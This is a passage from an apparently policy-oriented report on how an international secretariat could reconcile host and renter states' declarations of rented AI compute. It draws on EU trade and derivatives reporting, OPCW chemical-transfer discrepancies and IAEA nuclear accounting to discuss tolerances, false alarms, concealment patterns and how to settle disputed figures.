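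Comparing figures from more than two states helps to locate the source of a discrepancy. If R's figures are about 6% below those of every host it rents from, the most likely cause is R's own survey. If they agree with every host except H, the secretariat should look at the rentals between H and R. This is partly why the three central banks chose to work as a group of three.

These patterns overlap in practice, and a state can make two errors that offset each other. R seems to have omitted the remaining 20, but H could equally have declared 20 too much, for example by including hours for which a provider had already credited its customer.

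### Matching providers and contracts

A gap of 20 between two countries gives an investigator little idea of where to look. The secretariat can narrow the search by comparing the figures for each provider in H. In the example, H has three providers, and the reseller rents from provider C.

| Provider | H's figure | R's figure | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 210 | −10 |
| B | 100 | 75 | +25 |
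| C, through the reseller | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| Total | 360 | 340 | +20 |

The gross discrepancy is now 40, twice what the comparison of states showed. Provider B seems to be the main problem, but the table can't show whether one large contract is missing or every customer has slightly underreported. The secretariat needs individual contracts to determine which.

| Contract | H's entry | R's entry | Difference | Result |
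|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider A, 200 | Provider A, 200 | 0 | Agrees |
| 2 | Provider B, 78 | Provider B, 75 | 3 | Hours differ |
| 3 | Provider B, 10 | Provider A, 10 | 0 | Provider differs |
| 4 | Provider B, 12 | None | 12 | No partner |
| 5 | Provider C, 60 | Provider C, 55 | 5 | Hours differ |

The mismatch in contract 3 is harmless, because a customer named the wrong provider. It explains all of A's −10 and 10 of B's +25. Most of the real gap is contract 4, which is equal to about 1,370 H100s for a year and is missing from R's declaration. The secretariat still doesn't know why it is missing, but it can now ask about a specific contract.

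Statistical offices in the EU already send one another confidential monthly records of individual companies' exports within the EU, which the importing country can use in its own statistics. According to VATupdate's *The microdata exchange changes for Intrastat as of 2022* (2021), exporters have had to include the foreign customer's VAT number since January 2022. The importing country's office can then tell which of its companies bought the goods.

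Italy's statistical office, Istat, relies heavily on these records. Its *Statistical burden reduction and new monthly estimates of intra-EU imports* (2026) explains that the records cover about 95% of each member state's exports by value. In January 2026 Istat stopped requiring import reports from about 10,000 of the 14,000 companies that had been filing them, and it now estimates their imports from tax invoices and the partner countries' records. In tests on four months of 2025, the estimated total was within 0.4% of what the companies had reported.

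That result is a weaker test of mirror data than it seems, because most of the total comes from Italian invoices. The partners' records mainly supply the breakdown by product and country, where the estimate matches the companies' reports less closely. Germany's share of these imports was 24% in the estimate and 27% in the companies' reports. Istat also measured how closely the two agreed on the mix of products from each country, with 1 meaning an identical mix. France scored 0.97, Germany 0.77 and Czechia 0.46. A compute secretariat could likewise find that two states agree closely on the total but much less on whose chips make it up.

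The EU's rules for derivatives come closest to matching contracts. Both parties to a derivative, a financial contract whose value depends on something else such as an interest rate, must report it. Finberg (2025) explains that the parties should use the same unique transaction identifier so that their reports can be paired, and that the details in the paired reports should then match. This took years to work tolerably. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* describes an early official figure showing that most reports of swaps, a common type of derivative, did not properly match.

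The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)'s *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) shows that the share of derivative reports without a partner fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to between 10% and 12% at the end of 2025. These shares aren't directly comparable with the figure given earlier, because a report can have a partner whose details disagree. ESMA attributes much of the fall to a standard reporting format introduced in 2024. For loans of securities and similar deals, ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) describes the number of reports without a partner as falling but still too high.

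More than a decade after the system began, roughly one derivative report in ten still had no matching report, despite a legal duty to report and a shared identifier. A compute register would have far fewer contracts, and providers could print the identifier on each one when they sign it. Even so, treating every missing match in the first few years as a sign of concealment would be unwise. ESMA also warns that when two parties report different numbers of trades, nobody can tell in advance which party or country is responsible.

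Cost is a good argument against matching at this level. ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) identifies reporting by both parties, and reconciling their reports, as one of the three main sources of cost in the EU's system. It concludes that the benefit to supervisors doesn't justify this cost where the two reports largely duplicate each other. The most practical interim change in its analysis would be to extend an arrangement in which one party reports for both.

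The argument is weaker for compute. EU regulators can usually demand records from either party to a trade, so a second report often adds little. H's government has no such power over R's companies, and letting one party report for both would defeat the purpose of paired declarations. Cost is still a reason to start with states and providers, and to compare contracts only where a provider's figures differ significantly.

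That may be enough, because a few companies often account for most of a discrepancy. When the three central banks examined direct investment, meaning investment large enough to give the investor influence over a foreign company, a single company accounted for 70% to 90% of the gap in several cases. For credit between trading companies, the gap was spread over many medium-sized transactions. AI rentals are probably more like direct investment, because individual clusters are so large.

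### Protecting business secrets

A list of contracts would reveal how much computing each AI developer has and who each provider's customers are. Companies would object to a rival's government seeing the list, and governments might object on their companies' behalf.

One solution is to let a trusted secretariat see both lists and tell each government only which of its own entries have a problem. In the example, R would learn that provider B has a customer from R that R failed to declare. H would learn that R's figures for two contracts are lower than its own.

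The ECB's project had some of these features. Its participants shared company records in an online workspace with restricted access, and exchanged only the records needed to explain a particular gap. For direct investment, Accoto and colleagues report that it was then easy to identify the companies behind a discrepancy. For services, they found it difficult to share the underlying survey results, and they expected no reconciliation of the discrepancies in transport services. Compute is also a service, so negotiators would be wise to settle the legal right to share company records before anyone files a declaration.

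The three central banks also belong to the same European system of central banks and have cooperated for decades, an advantage that H and R may lack. Two rival powers might not trust any secretariat with a complete list of who rents which chips, especially if its staff included each other's nationals.

Cryptography could reduce how much the secretariat needs to know. The governments of H and R could share a secret key, withheld from the secretariat, and each run its contract numbers through a keyed hash, a function that uses the key to turn a number into a code. The same number and key always produce the same code, but someone without the key can't practically recover the number from the code. The governments would send the secretariat only the codes and the chip-hours, so it could pair the entries without learning any company's name.

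If the governments hashed company names instead of contract numbers, an official with the key who obtained the other side's codes could hash the names of every well-known AI developer and look for matches. Long random contract numbers would prevent this guessing. The numbers would also have to be identical on both forms, because a missing hyphen produces a completely different code. A clerk comparing the original numbers would notice that they were nearly the same, but a program comparing the codes would report two unmatched contracts.

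A more elaborate method, private set intersection, could remove the need for the secretariat. It lets two parties learn which identifiers they have in common without revealing the rest to each other. The EU systems described above appear to rely on ordinary identifiers and trusted institutions, so their record is not evidence that either cryptographic method would work for compute declarations.

Both methods give more protection to contracts that match than to contracts that don't. The secretariat could establish that H's list contains an unmatched entry of 12 million chip-hours, but R could not look for the missing customer until H identified it.

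## Setting a tolerance for discrepancies

The corrections in the worked example left 20 million chip-hours that H had declared and R had not, or 5.6% of H's 360 million. The tolerance is the size below which the secretariat leaves a discrepancy alone, so it determines whether the secretariat looks further into this one.

A 10% tolerance comes to 36 million chip-hours, so the secretariat would have accepted the discrepancy when it was still 35 million, without asking about late invoices or comparing contracts. A 5% tolerance comes to 18 million, so even the 20 million left at the end would need an explanation. Both percentages are round numbers with no evidence behind them. Officials who compare paired records of chemicals and of nuclear material have solved the same problem in quite different ways.

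### Fixed quantities for chemicals

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states declare each year how much they traded of certain chemicals that could help someone make chemical weapons. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, compare each exporter's figure with the importer's. The tolerance is the same as the reporting threshold. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form*, a difference counts as a discrepancy only if it exceeds the quantity at which states must declare the chemical.

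| Class of chemical | Example | Tolerance for a year's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A* | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg |
| Schedule 2A | Amiton, a highly toxic former pesticide | 100 kg |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | Triethanolamine, common in cosmetics | 30 tonnes |

The tolerance is smallest for chemicals that could do the most harm in small amounts, and it doesn't depend on the size of the trade. In one of the OPCW's examples, state A declares 55 tonnes of exports of a Schedule 3 chemical to state B, which declares 20 tonnes of imports. The 35-tonne difference exceeds the limit, so OPCW staff write to both governments. A checks its records, finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different chemical, and corrects its figure to 35 tonnes. The remaining 15-tonne difference is more than 40% of the corrected figure,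 but it no longer counts as a discrepancy. If two states traded 10,000 tonnes, a difference of just over 0.3% would be enough for OPCW staff to write to them.

The mislabelled 20 tonnes also caused an error in the record of the other chemical. A had exported 31 tonnes of it but knew of only 11, so it entered "<30" on the form. B declared 32. OPCW staff had no exact figure to compare with B's, so they reported nothing. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) allows the "<30" entry for any flow below the threshold, though states may give the exact figure. An exact figure would have shown a gap of 21 tonnes in the opposite direction to the first gap, and two opposite gaps are the usual sign of a wrong label, so a compute agreement should probably require exact figures.

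A fixed limit is easy to apply, and nobody needs statistics to understand it. But it works badly when flows differ greatly in size, as compute rentals do.

### Measurement error for nuclear material

When uranium or plutonium moves between plants, the receiving plant can measure it again. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert such material to weapons, defines the gap between the shipper's stated amount and the receiver's measurement as the "shipper/receiver difference" in its safeguards glossary. Some difference is normal because scales and laboratory tests are never perfectly accurate. The plant has to judge whether a difference is larger than measurement error could explain.

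Coleman (2023), in *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, explains how the nuclear company Westinghouse approaches this at a fuel plant. Staff estimate the standard deviation of each side's figure, which describes the typical size of its errors. They square the two standard deviations to get variances, and combine them:

> limit of error = 2 × √(shipper's variance + receiver's variance)

If measurement is the only source of error, about 95% of differences should fall within this limit. The calculation excludes theft, clerical mistakes and faulty calibration so that they stand out.

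American plants of this kind must resolve a difference if it is statistically significant and also exceeds 500 grams of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Suppose a plant receives 50 kg of uranium-235, and each side's figure has a standard deviation of 100 grams. The limit of error is then about 283 grams. A difference of 400 grams exceeds that limit, but the rule doesn't require the plant to resolve it because it is below 500 grams. Coleman says plants investigate such cases anyway, with an effort that depends on the risk. Another US rule, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), similarly requires an investigation if a difference exceeds two standard deviations and also exceeds 200 grams of plutonium or 300 grams of uranium-235.

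Both limits in grams are far below the amount needed for a bomb. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", from which someone might be able to make one, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At a large plant, honest error can easily exceed that. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for a plant's accounts ranges from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing. If a reprocessing plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium between two stocktakes, 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Someone could take enough for a bomb without making the accounts look unusual, which is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

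### A rule for compute

A difference that must exceed two limits must exceed the larger of them, so the American nuclear rules suggest a simple formula for compute:

> investigate if the discrepancy, ignoring its sign, exceeds the larger of a fixed amount and a share of the flow

The fixed part of the tolerance keeps the secretariat from pursuing small discrepancies, and the part set as a share of the flow allows for the larger honest errors in larger flows. To set the fixed part, negotiators need a compute equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards. One candidate is the compute needed to train a model that regulators would care about.

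An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The 20 million chip-hours missing from R's declaration could therefore supply:

> 20 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> operations × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The missing chip-hours could have trained a model well above that threshold, and the single missing contract of 12 million chip-hours would have been enough to exceed it.

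Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly achieve around 50% in training, which would lower the figure to 5.6 million, and training with 8-bit operations could lower it further. Negotiators might also prefer a higher threshold than the EU's, because the largest models now use many times more computing. Still, 7 million is a convenient starting point. A rental at the US threshold for remote access would supply nearly that many chip-hours in a year, so an agreement that used that threshold for reporting would have a tolerance close to its reporting threshold, as the chemical treaty does.

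Combining this fixed amount with a share of 5% gives the following tolerances:

| Yearly flow (million chip-hours) | 5% of the flow | Tolerance | Training it could hide (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 7 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 140 | 7 | 7 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 360 | 18 | 18 | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

In the last row, the pair of states with the most rentals gets the largest allowance. This is a serious weakness, because the allowance could hide a training run 14 times the size of the EU's threshold. Using the smaller of the two limits would in theory prevent this, but it would also cause frequent false alarms. If honest errors had a standard deviation of 3%, a limit of 7 million on a flow of 2,000 million would trigger an investigation in about nine years out of ten, even if nobody had concealed anything. For very large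 flows, the secretariat would have to compare individual providers or contracts instead of relying on the total.

### False alarms and missed rentals

Nobody has measured how far honest compute declarations differ, so any calculation of a tolerance's performance rests on assumptions. The calculation here assumes that honest discrepancies follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3% of the flow, which is 10.8 million chip-hours for H and R. It also assumes 200 flows between pairs of states, counting each direction separately, which is roughly the number there would be if 15 states all rented to one another. Finally, it assumes that every flow is large enough for the tolerance's percentage to apply instead of its fixed amount.

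| Tolerance | Standard deviations | Limit for H and R (million chip-hours) | Chance of catching a hidden 20 million in one year | Expected false alarms a year | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 18.0 | 57% | 19 | Over 99% |
| 6% | 2.0 | 21.6 | 44% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 7.7% | 2.6 | 27.8 | 23% | 2 | 87% |
| 9% | 3.0 | 32.4 | 12.5% | 0.5 | 42% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 36.0 | 7% | 0.2 | 16% |

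The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm probability of about 1% per test, which corresponds to the middle row. A tolerance of three standard deviations is a common choice for a cautious test, but here it would miss the hidden 20 million seven times out of eight. There would still be a 42% chance of at least one false alarm in the system each year.

The number of false alarms an agreement can tolerate depends on the response to each one. Sending 19 unnecessary letters a year asking two governments to check their figures seems manageable, but 19 accusations of cheating would probably end the agreement. Two limits would therefore make sense. The secretariat could send a letter when a discrepancy exceeds the larger of 7 million chip-hours and 5%, and open a formal investigation if more than 9% remains unexplained. The fuel plants that Coleman describes already do something similar when they look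 into differences too small to trigger the regulator's rule.

Better records would help more than any choice of limit. If the standard deviation fell from 3% to 1.5%, a test at three standard deviations would catch the hidden 20 million 76% of the time instead of 12.5%, with no more false alarms. Catching it 90% of the time would require a standard deviation of about 1.3%. Most of the improvement would have to come from the weaker record. For example, if the standard deviation is 1% for the host's figure and 2.8% for the renter's, the two combine to about 3%, and a perfect host record would reduce that only to 2.8%.

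There is some reason to expect such an improvement, because chips are easier to count than uranium powder. The IAEA distinguishes plants that handle loose material from sites such as most reactors, where the material stays in separate, identifiable items. At a reactor, the amount unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result needs investigation. A contract for a fixed number of chips is closer to the reactor case, since the host and the renter should arrive at the same number of chip-hours. The tolerance for an individual contract could therefore be close to zero.

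The errors in a national total would come from customers who didn't answer, late invoices and different definitions. These are mistakes, which the IAEA's estimates of measurement error exclude. They also may not follow a bell curve. One official who enters thousands as millions can produce a discrepancy that would be practically impossible under a bell curve, so false alarms could be more frequent than the table indicates.

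### Adding up several years

A renter that knew the tolerance could stay just below it. With a 5% limit, R could omit 17 million chip-hours from its declaration every year without getting a letter, as long as honest errors didn't push the discrepancy over the limit. The IAEA calls taking nuclear material in many small amounts "protracted diversion", and it lists hiding a theft within the shipper/receiver difference as a concealment method.

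Adding up the discrepancies over several years makes concealment harder. If R conceals 20 million chip-hours every year, the total reaches 80 million after four years. Honest errors that are independent from year to year partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum only doubles, from 10.8 million to 21.6 million. A test at three standard deviations then has a 76% chance of catching R.

Errors often persist, however. A scale that reads slightly high does so every time, and repeating the measurement doesn't help. The equivalent for compute might be a survey that misses the same small customers every year. The benefit of waiting depends heavily on how much of the error is of this kind:

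| Honest errors from year to year | Standard deviation of the four-year sum (million chip-hours) | Chance of catching a hidden 80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21.6 | 76% |
| Half of the variance persists | 34.2 | 26% |
| Identical every year | 43.2 | 12.5% |

If errors are identical every year, four years of data are no better than one. A secretariat that wrongly assumed that errors were independent from year to year would also set its limit too low and flag about 13% of honest pairs, or 27 out of 200.

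Subtracting a known bias from the discrepancy is risky when one side has a reason to under-declare. If R's figures have always been 10% below H's, the secretariat might conclude that R's survey misses 10% of rentals and allow for it in future. R would keep that allowance even if the 10% had been a concealed rental. The secretariat should therefore subtract the bias only if it has found the missing customers, or at least a sample of them.

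Four years is also long enough for R to have trained several models, so a cumulative test is better at deterring repeated concealment than at stopping a single project. Quarterly tests would be faster but would miss smaller amounts. The fixed amount should stay at 7 million chip-hours for a quarter, since a model needs the same computing however long the reporting period is. If there were no other errors, a renter that hid 5 million chip-hours each quarter would pass all four quarterly tests but fail the annual one, so the secretariat would need to run both.

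### Splitting rentals among many hosts

R could also spread the concealed rentals across countries. Suppose it rents 36 million chip-hours from each of ten hosts, instead of 360 million from H. Five per cent of each flow is 1.8 million, so the fixed amount of 7 million applies. If R omits 6 million from its figure for each host, none of the ten discrepancies exceeds the tolerance, but together they total 60 million chip-hours, enough for about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

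The secretariat can detect this by testing R's total as well as each pair:

> renter's total discrepancy = all hosts' figures for the renter − the renter's own total

The hosts declare 360 million and R declares 300 million. The discrepancy of 60 million is far above the 5% tolerance of 18 million. It would also be hard to explain as honest error. Even if a flaw in R's own survey affected all ten figures equally, the standard deviation of the total would be only 10.8 million, and the discrepancy is more than five times that.

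R might try to pass the test by omitting 60 million chip-hours from some hosts and declaring 60 million too many from others. But its national total would then be correct, so R would gain nothing under a cap. The errors could still hide which provider supplied the chips, so the secretariat should keep testing the pairs.

Testing the total covers only rentals that the hosts have declared, so it would miss any that R's companies kept below the reporting threshold. Each host could close most of this gap by declaring one combined figure for its small rentals to each renter state. The chemical treaty similarly applies its thresholds to a state's total trade in a chemical. In one of the OPCW's examples, two governments wrongly apply the one-tonne threshold to each company. One declares 1.2 tonnes of exports and the other 2.6 tonnes of imports, so this error alone makes the discrepancy exceed the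 tolerance.

### What a trial exchange would measure

Negotiators can choose the fixed amount by deciding how large a concealed training run they are willing to miss. To choose the share sensibly, they need to know the standard deviation of honest discrepancies, how much of that variation persists from year to year, and whether one state's errors are similar across all its partners. They could measure all of these in a trial exchange, before any declaration had consequences.

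The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) draws on more than 30 years of measurements by nuclear inspectors, paired with the values that states declared for the same material. Analysts separate random errors from systematic ones, and outside experts then agree on the accuracy an ordinary laboratory should achieve. These accuracy levels are targets rather than legal requirements, and the IAEA revises them as measurement methods change.

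For compute, a group of states with little reason to deceive one another could exchange monthly figures for two years. Each pair's average gap would indicate the persistent error, and the variation around that average would indicate the random error. The group would need to be fairly large, because with only 20 independent comparisons the estimated standard deviation could plausibly be wrong by a quarter. If the estimate were too low by that much, a limit set at three standard deviations would actually be little more than two.

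Both sides would also have to produce their figures separately. If the renter states copied the providers' invoices, the discrepancies would be close to zero and the trial would suggest a very tight tolerance, which honest states would constantly exceed if they later used their customers' own logs. Nuclear rules guard against copying in two ways. Plants that report to the IAEA use a code to show whether they measured a batch themselves or took the figure from elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires companies that receive even one gram of uranium-235 or plutonium from abroad to test its weight and enrichment independently.

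A state could still conceal rentals during the trial. The secretariat would then mistake the gap for honest error and set the tolerance too high. If it dropped every unusually large discrepancy from the data, it would set the tolerance too low, because some of those discrepancies would be honest mistakes that will happen again. The best safeguard is to investigate every discrepancy in the trial, including the small ones, and to base the tolerance on those the secretariat can trace to honest mistakes. That would be expensive, but a trial would involve far fewer contracts than the full system.

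## Investigating a discrepancy and settling the figure

The 20 million chip-hours still unexplained in the worked example exceed a 5% tolerance, so the secretariat would write to H and R. Officials in both governments would then try to explain the discrepancy. If they failed, the agreement would still need a figure for each national total. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed procedure for investigating discrepancies, but it offers little help with choosing the figure. It doesn't cap its members' legal trade with one another in the chemicals concerned, so no government's compliance depends on a single agreed number.

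### The letter and the reply form

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare each year's trade in scheduled chemicals by the end of the following March. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy can arise because one state declares trade that the other leaves out, or because both declare it but their figures differ by too much.

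OPCW staff send a letter about each discrepancy to both governments. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) says that staff improved these letters after building a new database module in 2017. The letters can now include what the other government has already found, and they leave out cases that governments have resolved. Staff also give each discrepancy its own code, so officials can discuss it by ordinary email as long as they don't name the other state. Letters about compute discrepancies would need a similar code, because two country names and a quantity could identify a large customer.

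Governments reply on a form with a menu of causes. The last column here is an inference about compute.

| Cause | Example from the chemical trade | Must the state change its declaration? | Likely equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting error | Officials enter litres as kilograms | Yes | Officials enter chip-hours in thousands |
| Wrong chemical | Officials declare one listed chemical as another | Yes | Officials enter B200s as H100s |
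| Quantity | Officials count the whole weight of a mixture instead of the listed chemical in it | Yes | Officials count a whole cluster when the customer rented part of it |
| Missing declaration | A state hasn't filed for the year | It must file | The renter state hasn't surveyed its companies |
| Year-end shipment | Goods leave in December and arrive in January | No | A customer books December's hours in January |
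| National thresholds | One state declares weaker mixtures than the treaty requires | No | One state declares rentals below the reporting threshold |
| Not identified | Officials check their records and find no mistake | No, they confirm it | The provider's and customer's logs both look right |
| Other | An exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | Sometimes | The host names the reseller's country as the renter state |

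A government that selects one of the first three causes allows OPCW staff to amend its declaration. For a year-end shipment, staff subtract the quantity from the discrepancies in both years. Drafting errors are among the most common causes. For example, officials in a country that uses the comma as a decimal point would read "1,500 tonnes" as 1.5 tonnes.

One of the OPCW's worked examples involves a mixture that has its own number in a standard catalogue of chemicals. State A declares 58 tonnes of exports under that number. State B declares the same delivery as 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient and 35.4 tonnes of the other. A line-by-line comparison gives three discrepancies, of 58, 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes, although nothing is missing. Once a government explains the cause, OPCW staff cancel all three in their own system, and neither state has to file again. If A had declared 60 tonnes, the explanation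 would cover only 58. The other 2 tonnes would be a new discrepancy, and one of the states would have to correct its figure.

Similarly, a compute provider could easily declare the rental of a complete system under one product name, while the customer lists the different chips inside it.

In another example, the figures differ even though both governments are right. State A declares any mixture containing more than 10% of a certain chemical, while state B uses the treaty's limit of 30%. A therefore declares 25.8 tonnes of exports and B declares 21 tonnes of imports. The treaty allows A to be stricter, so neither government has to change anything, and a similar gap will probably appear the next year. Actual national rules also differ. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), the United Kingdom sets no minimum quantity for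 declaring these chemicals, so its totals can include small shipments that a trading partner leaves out.

OPCW staff need only an explanation to close such a case. Under a compute agreement with a cap, someone would also have to decide whether the extra 4.8 counted toward the cap. It would therefore be better to forbid stricter national rules or have governments mark the additional entries so that the secretariat can exclude them.

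The reply "not identified" leaves the case open. Both governments can check their records, find nothing wrong and confirm figures that can't both be right. The OPCW's guidance has no rule for choosing between the two figures. It also doesn't require invoices or shipping papers with a reply, since the form covers only the cause, the quantity it explains and the new figure. That is probably enough when a correction has no further consequences. If a correction could bring a government back under a compute cap, the secretariat should ask for documents and keep the original figure on file.

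### How often the declarations disagree

For 2019, governments declared 817 transfers above the treaty's thresholds, and 581 of them, involving 92 states, showed discrepancies. The latest count covers trade in 2023 (OPCW, 2025). The table also uses the OPCW's annual reports for 2021, 2022 (OPCW, 2023) and 2023 (OPCW, 2024), each of which gives figures for the previous year's trade.

| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
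|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 829 | 546 | 66% | 83 |
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2020 | 823 | 613 | 74% | 94 |
| 2021 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
| 2022 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

So two declarations compared under this treaty normally don't match. None of the annual reports on 2021 to 2024 gives the share of discrepancies that governments later resolved. After the count, each adds only that staff continued to follow up with the governments. An outsider can't tell whether most cases end with a corrected typing error or with no reply. A compute secretariat should publish the number of discrepancies resolved and the cause of each, because without them readers can infer very little about compliance from a high discrepancy rate.

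Some of the disagreement comes from governments that file late or not at all. For 2023, 26 of the 102 states that filed annual declarations missed the deadline. According to those declarations, 124 states traded Schedule 3 chemicals, so at least 22 traded without filing. Some of them may have traded too little to have to declare. The OPCW (2015) tracked a more worrying group of states, which filed no trade data despite repeated discrepancies with their partners' figures. There were four such states in 2014, half the number the OPCW had set as its target.

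Better-organised governments also have trouble resolving discrepancies. In October 2024, 27 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, officials from 16 countries, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, compared their methods at a workshop in Madrid, according to the OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025).

### What a common definition changed

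For the treaty's first decade, members had no agreed meaning for "import" and "export". In December 2008 they adopted guidelines that, for these declarations, define both by the physical movement of a chemical between states' territories. Transit doesn't count, even if the goods change ships or wait in temporary storage on the way.

Suppose 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical travel from A to C through a port in B. Without a common definition, A might declare an export to B because the ship went there, while C might declare an import from A. B might declare nothing, or both an import and an export. Under the 2008 guidelines, A declares an export to C, C declares an import from A, and B declares nothing. This settles how to declare chemicals that pass through a third place, a question that causes much trouble for goods traded through Hong Kong.

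Governments still make these mistakes. The reply form's guidance, which uses examples from 2019, warns about exporters who name a transit country and about states that don't know what has entered their free ports. In 2017, nine years after the decision, 66% of the larger transfers still had discrepancies. Agreeing on a definition therefore left most of the work of reconciling the records to be done, though we can't tell from these figures how much worse the mismatch would have been without the guidelines.

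Better customs codes have had a similarly uncertain effect. The OPCW worked with the World Customs Organization to give the most traded chemicals their own codes, so that customs officers could recognise them. The first 33 chemicals received codes in 2017, and the 2022 edition covers 47, according to the OPCW (2023). The new codes may have helped, since the share of transfers with a discrepancy fell from 74% in 2021 to 71% in 2022. But the share was even lower in 2017, when fewer chemicals had codes, so the fall may be ordinary variation.

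A compute agreement would need a definition that is harder to settle, because customs officers can see a drum of chemicals cross a border, whereas the parent rule identifies the renter state by who owns a company. Negotiators would have to agree on the definition before the first declaration, but they shouldn't expect it to make most of the figures match.

### Applying the procedure to compute

If 70% of 200 compute flows failed to match, the secretariat would have to send inquiries about 140 of them a year. The calculation for a 5% tolerance gave only 19 false alarms, but it assumed that honest discrepancies had a standard deviation of 3%. The chemical treaty's experience gives some reason to think that assumption is optimistic, though it doesn't predict how often compute flows would fail to match. The OPCW's limits are fixed quantities, which can be a tiny share of a large flow. Many small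 dealers also trade in chemicals, whereas a few dozen companies probably account for most large AI rentals.

The chemical procedure would also be too slow. Governments had until March 2024 to declare a chemical shipped in January 2023, and the OPCW's count for that year appeared in late 2025. A developer could train several models in that time. Quarterly compute declarations would help only if governments also had to answer letters promptly. In 2004, the chemical treaty's Executive Council decided that members should answer requests to clarify a declaration within 90 days. For a compute letter about a handful of named contracts, 30 days might be enough.

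Investigators would also need access to the companies whose records could explain the discrepancy. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants, but a firm that only trades in the chemicals isn't a declarable facility, even if its paperwork caused the discrepancy. A compute agreement would have the same gap if it let inspectors into data centres but gave them no right to see a reseller's contracts. For most discrepancies, those contracts would be more useful than inspecting the chips again.

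In the worked example, three contracts account for the remaining 20 million chip-hours. The secretariat sends H and R a code for each contract, and they reply as follows. All figures are in millions of H100 chip-hours.

| Contract | H's entry | R's entry | What the replies establish | Corrected figure for H to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 | 75 | Provider B credited the customer for 3 during outages, and H didn't deduct them | 75 |
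| 5 | 60 | 55 | The reseller failed to sell 5 | 55 |
| 4 | 12 | None | H has a signed contract, but R says its company cancelled before using the chips | Disputed |

The unsold 5 million chip-hours count toward the state where the reseller's parent has its headquarters. H's corrected figure for its rentals to R is therefore 352 million, and R's is still 340 million. The remaining gap of 12 million is 3.4% of H's figure, which is within the tolerance for the flow as a whole. The secretariat should keep investigating anyway, because it knows which contract is in dispute and 12 million chip-hours are enough to train a model above the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

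### Why an average is the wrong answer

The OECD and the World Trade Organization have far too many conflicting records of services trade to investigate each one. The weights in their published average come from a symmetry index for each country, which is higher if its figures usually agree closely with its partners'. The country with the higher index gets more weight:

> balanced figure = (exporter's index × exporter's figure + importer's index × importer's figure) ÷ (exporter's index + importer's index)

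For compute, the host is the exporter and the renter is the importer. If H had an index of 0.9 and R an index of 0.6 (both invented), the balanced figure would be:

> (0.9 × 352 + 0.6 × 340) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 347.2

Averaging is a sensible method for an economist who wants a complete table in which world exports equal world imports. It requires no correspondence, and it should usually give a better result than trusting the exporter every time. Some averages will be too high and others too low, but many of these errors will cancel out when the economist adds up the flows.

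But in the dispute between H and R, the average of 347.2 million chip-hours is almost certainly wrong. The correct figure is 352 million if the company had the chips reserved for the year, and 340 million if it cancelled before the rental began. Suppose R's national cap is 345 million and it has no other compute. R complied if its own account is true, but exceeded the cap by 7 million if H's is. The average would put R over the cap by 2.2 million, an excess that neither government's records support. If the cap were 350 million, the average would put R within the limit even if H were right.

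The weights also depend on agreement rather than accuracy. A renter state that copies its partners' figures will get a high index, although its record adds no information. A host with excellent meters could have a low index if its partners survey their companies badly. The secretariat could weight by accuracy instead if it knew how large each side's errors usually were. With the standard deviations used earlier, 1% for the host and 2.8% for the renter, H would get 89% of the weight and the figure would be about 350.6. That would be a better estimate if the gap were due to measurement error, but not if it were due to a cancelled contract.

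Averaging would also leave R with a reason to under-declare. With the weights of 0.9 and 0.6, R's figure gets 40% of the total weight, so leaving out 100 million would lower R's total by 40 million.

### Choosing a rule for a disputed figure

Without a rule in the agreement, H would subtract 352 million and R would add 340 million, so the disputed 12 million would be in nobody's total. The other rules in the table avoid this in different ways. Each sum includes the reseller's unsold 5 million, and H's chips can supply 876 million in total.

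| Rule | H's total | R's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state uses its own figure | 519 | 340 | 864 |
| The higher figure counts | 519 | 352 | 876 |
| The host's figure counts | 519 | 352 | 876 |
| Weighted average | 523.8 | 347.2 | 876 |
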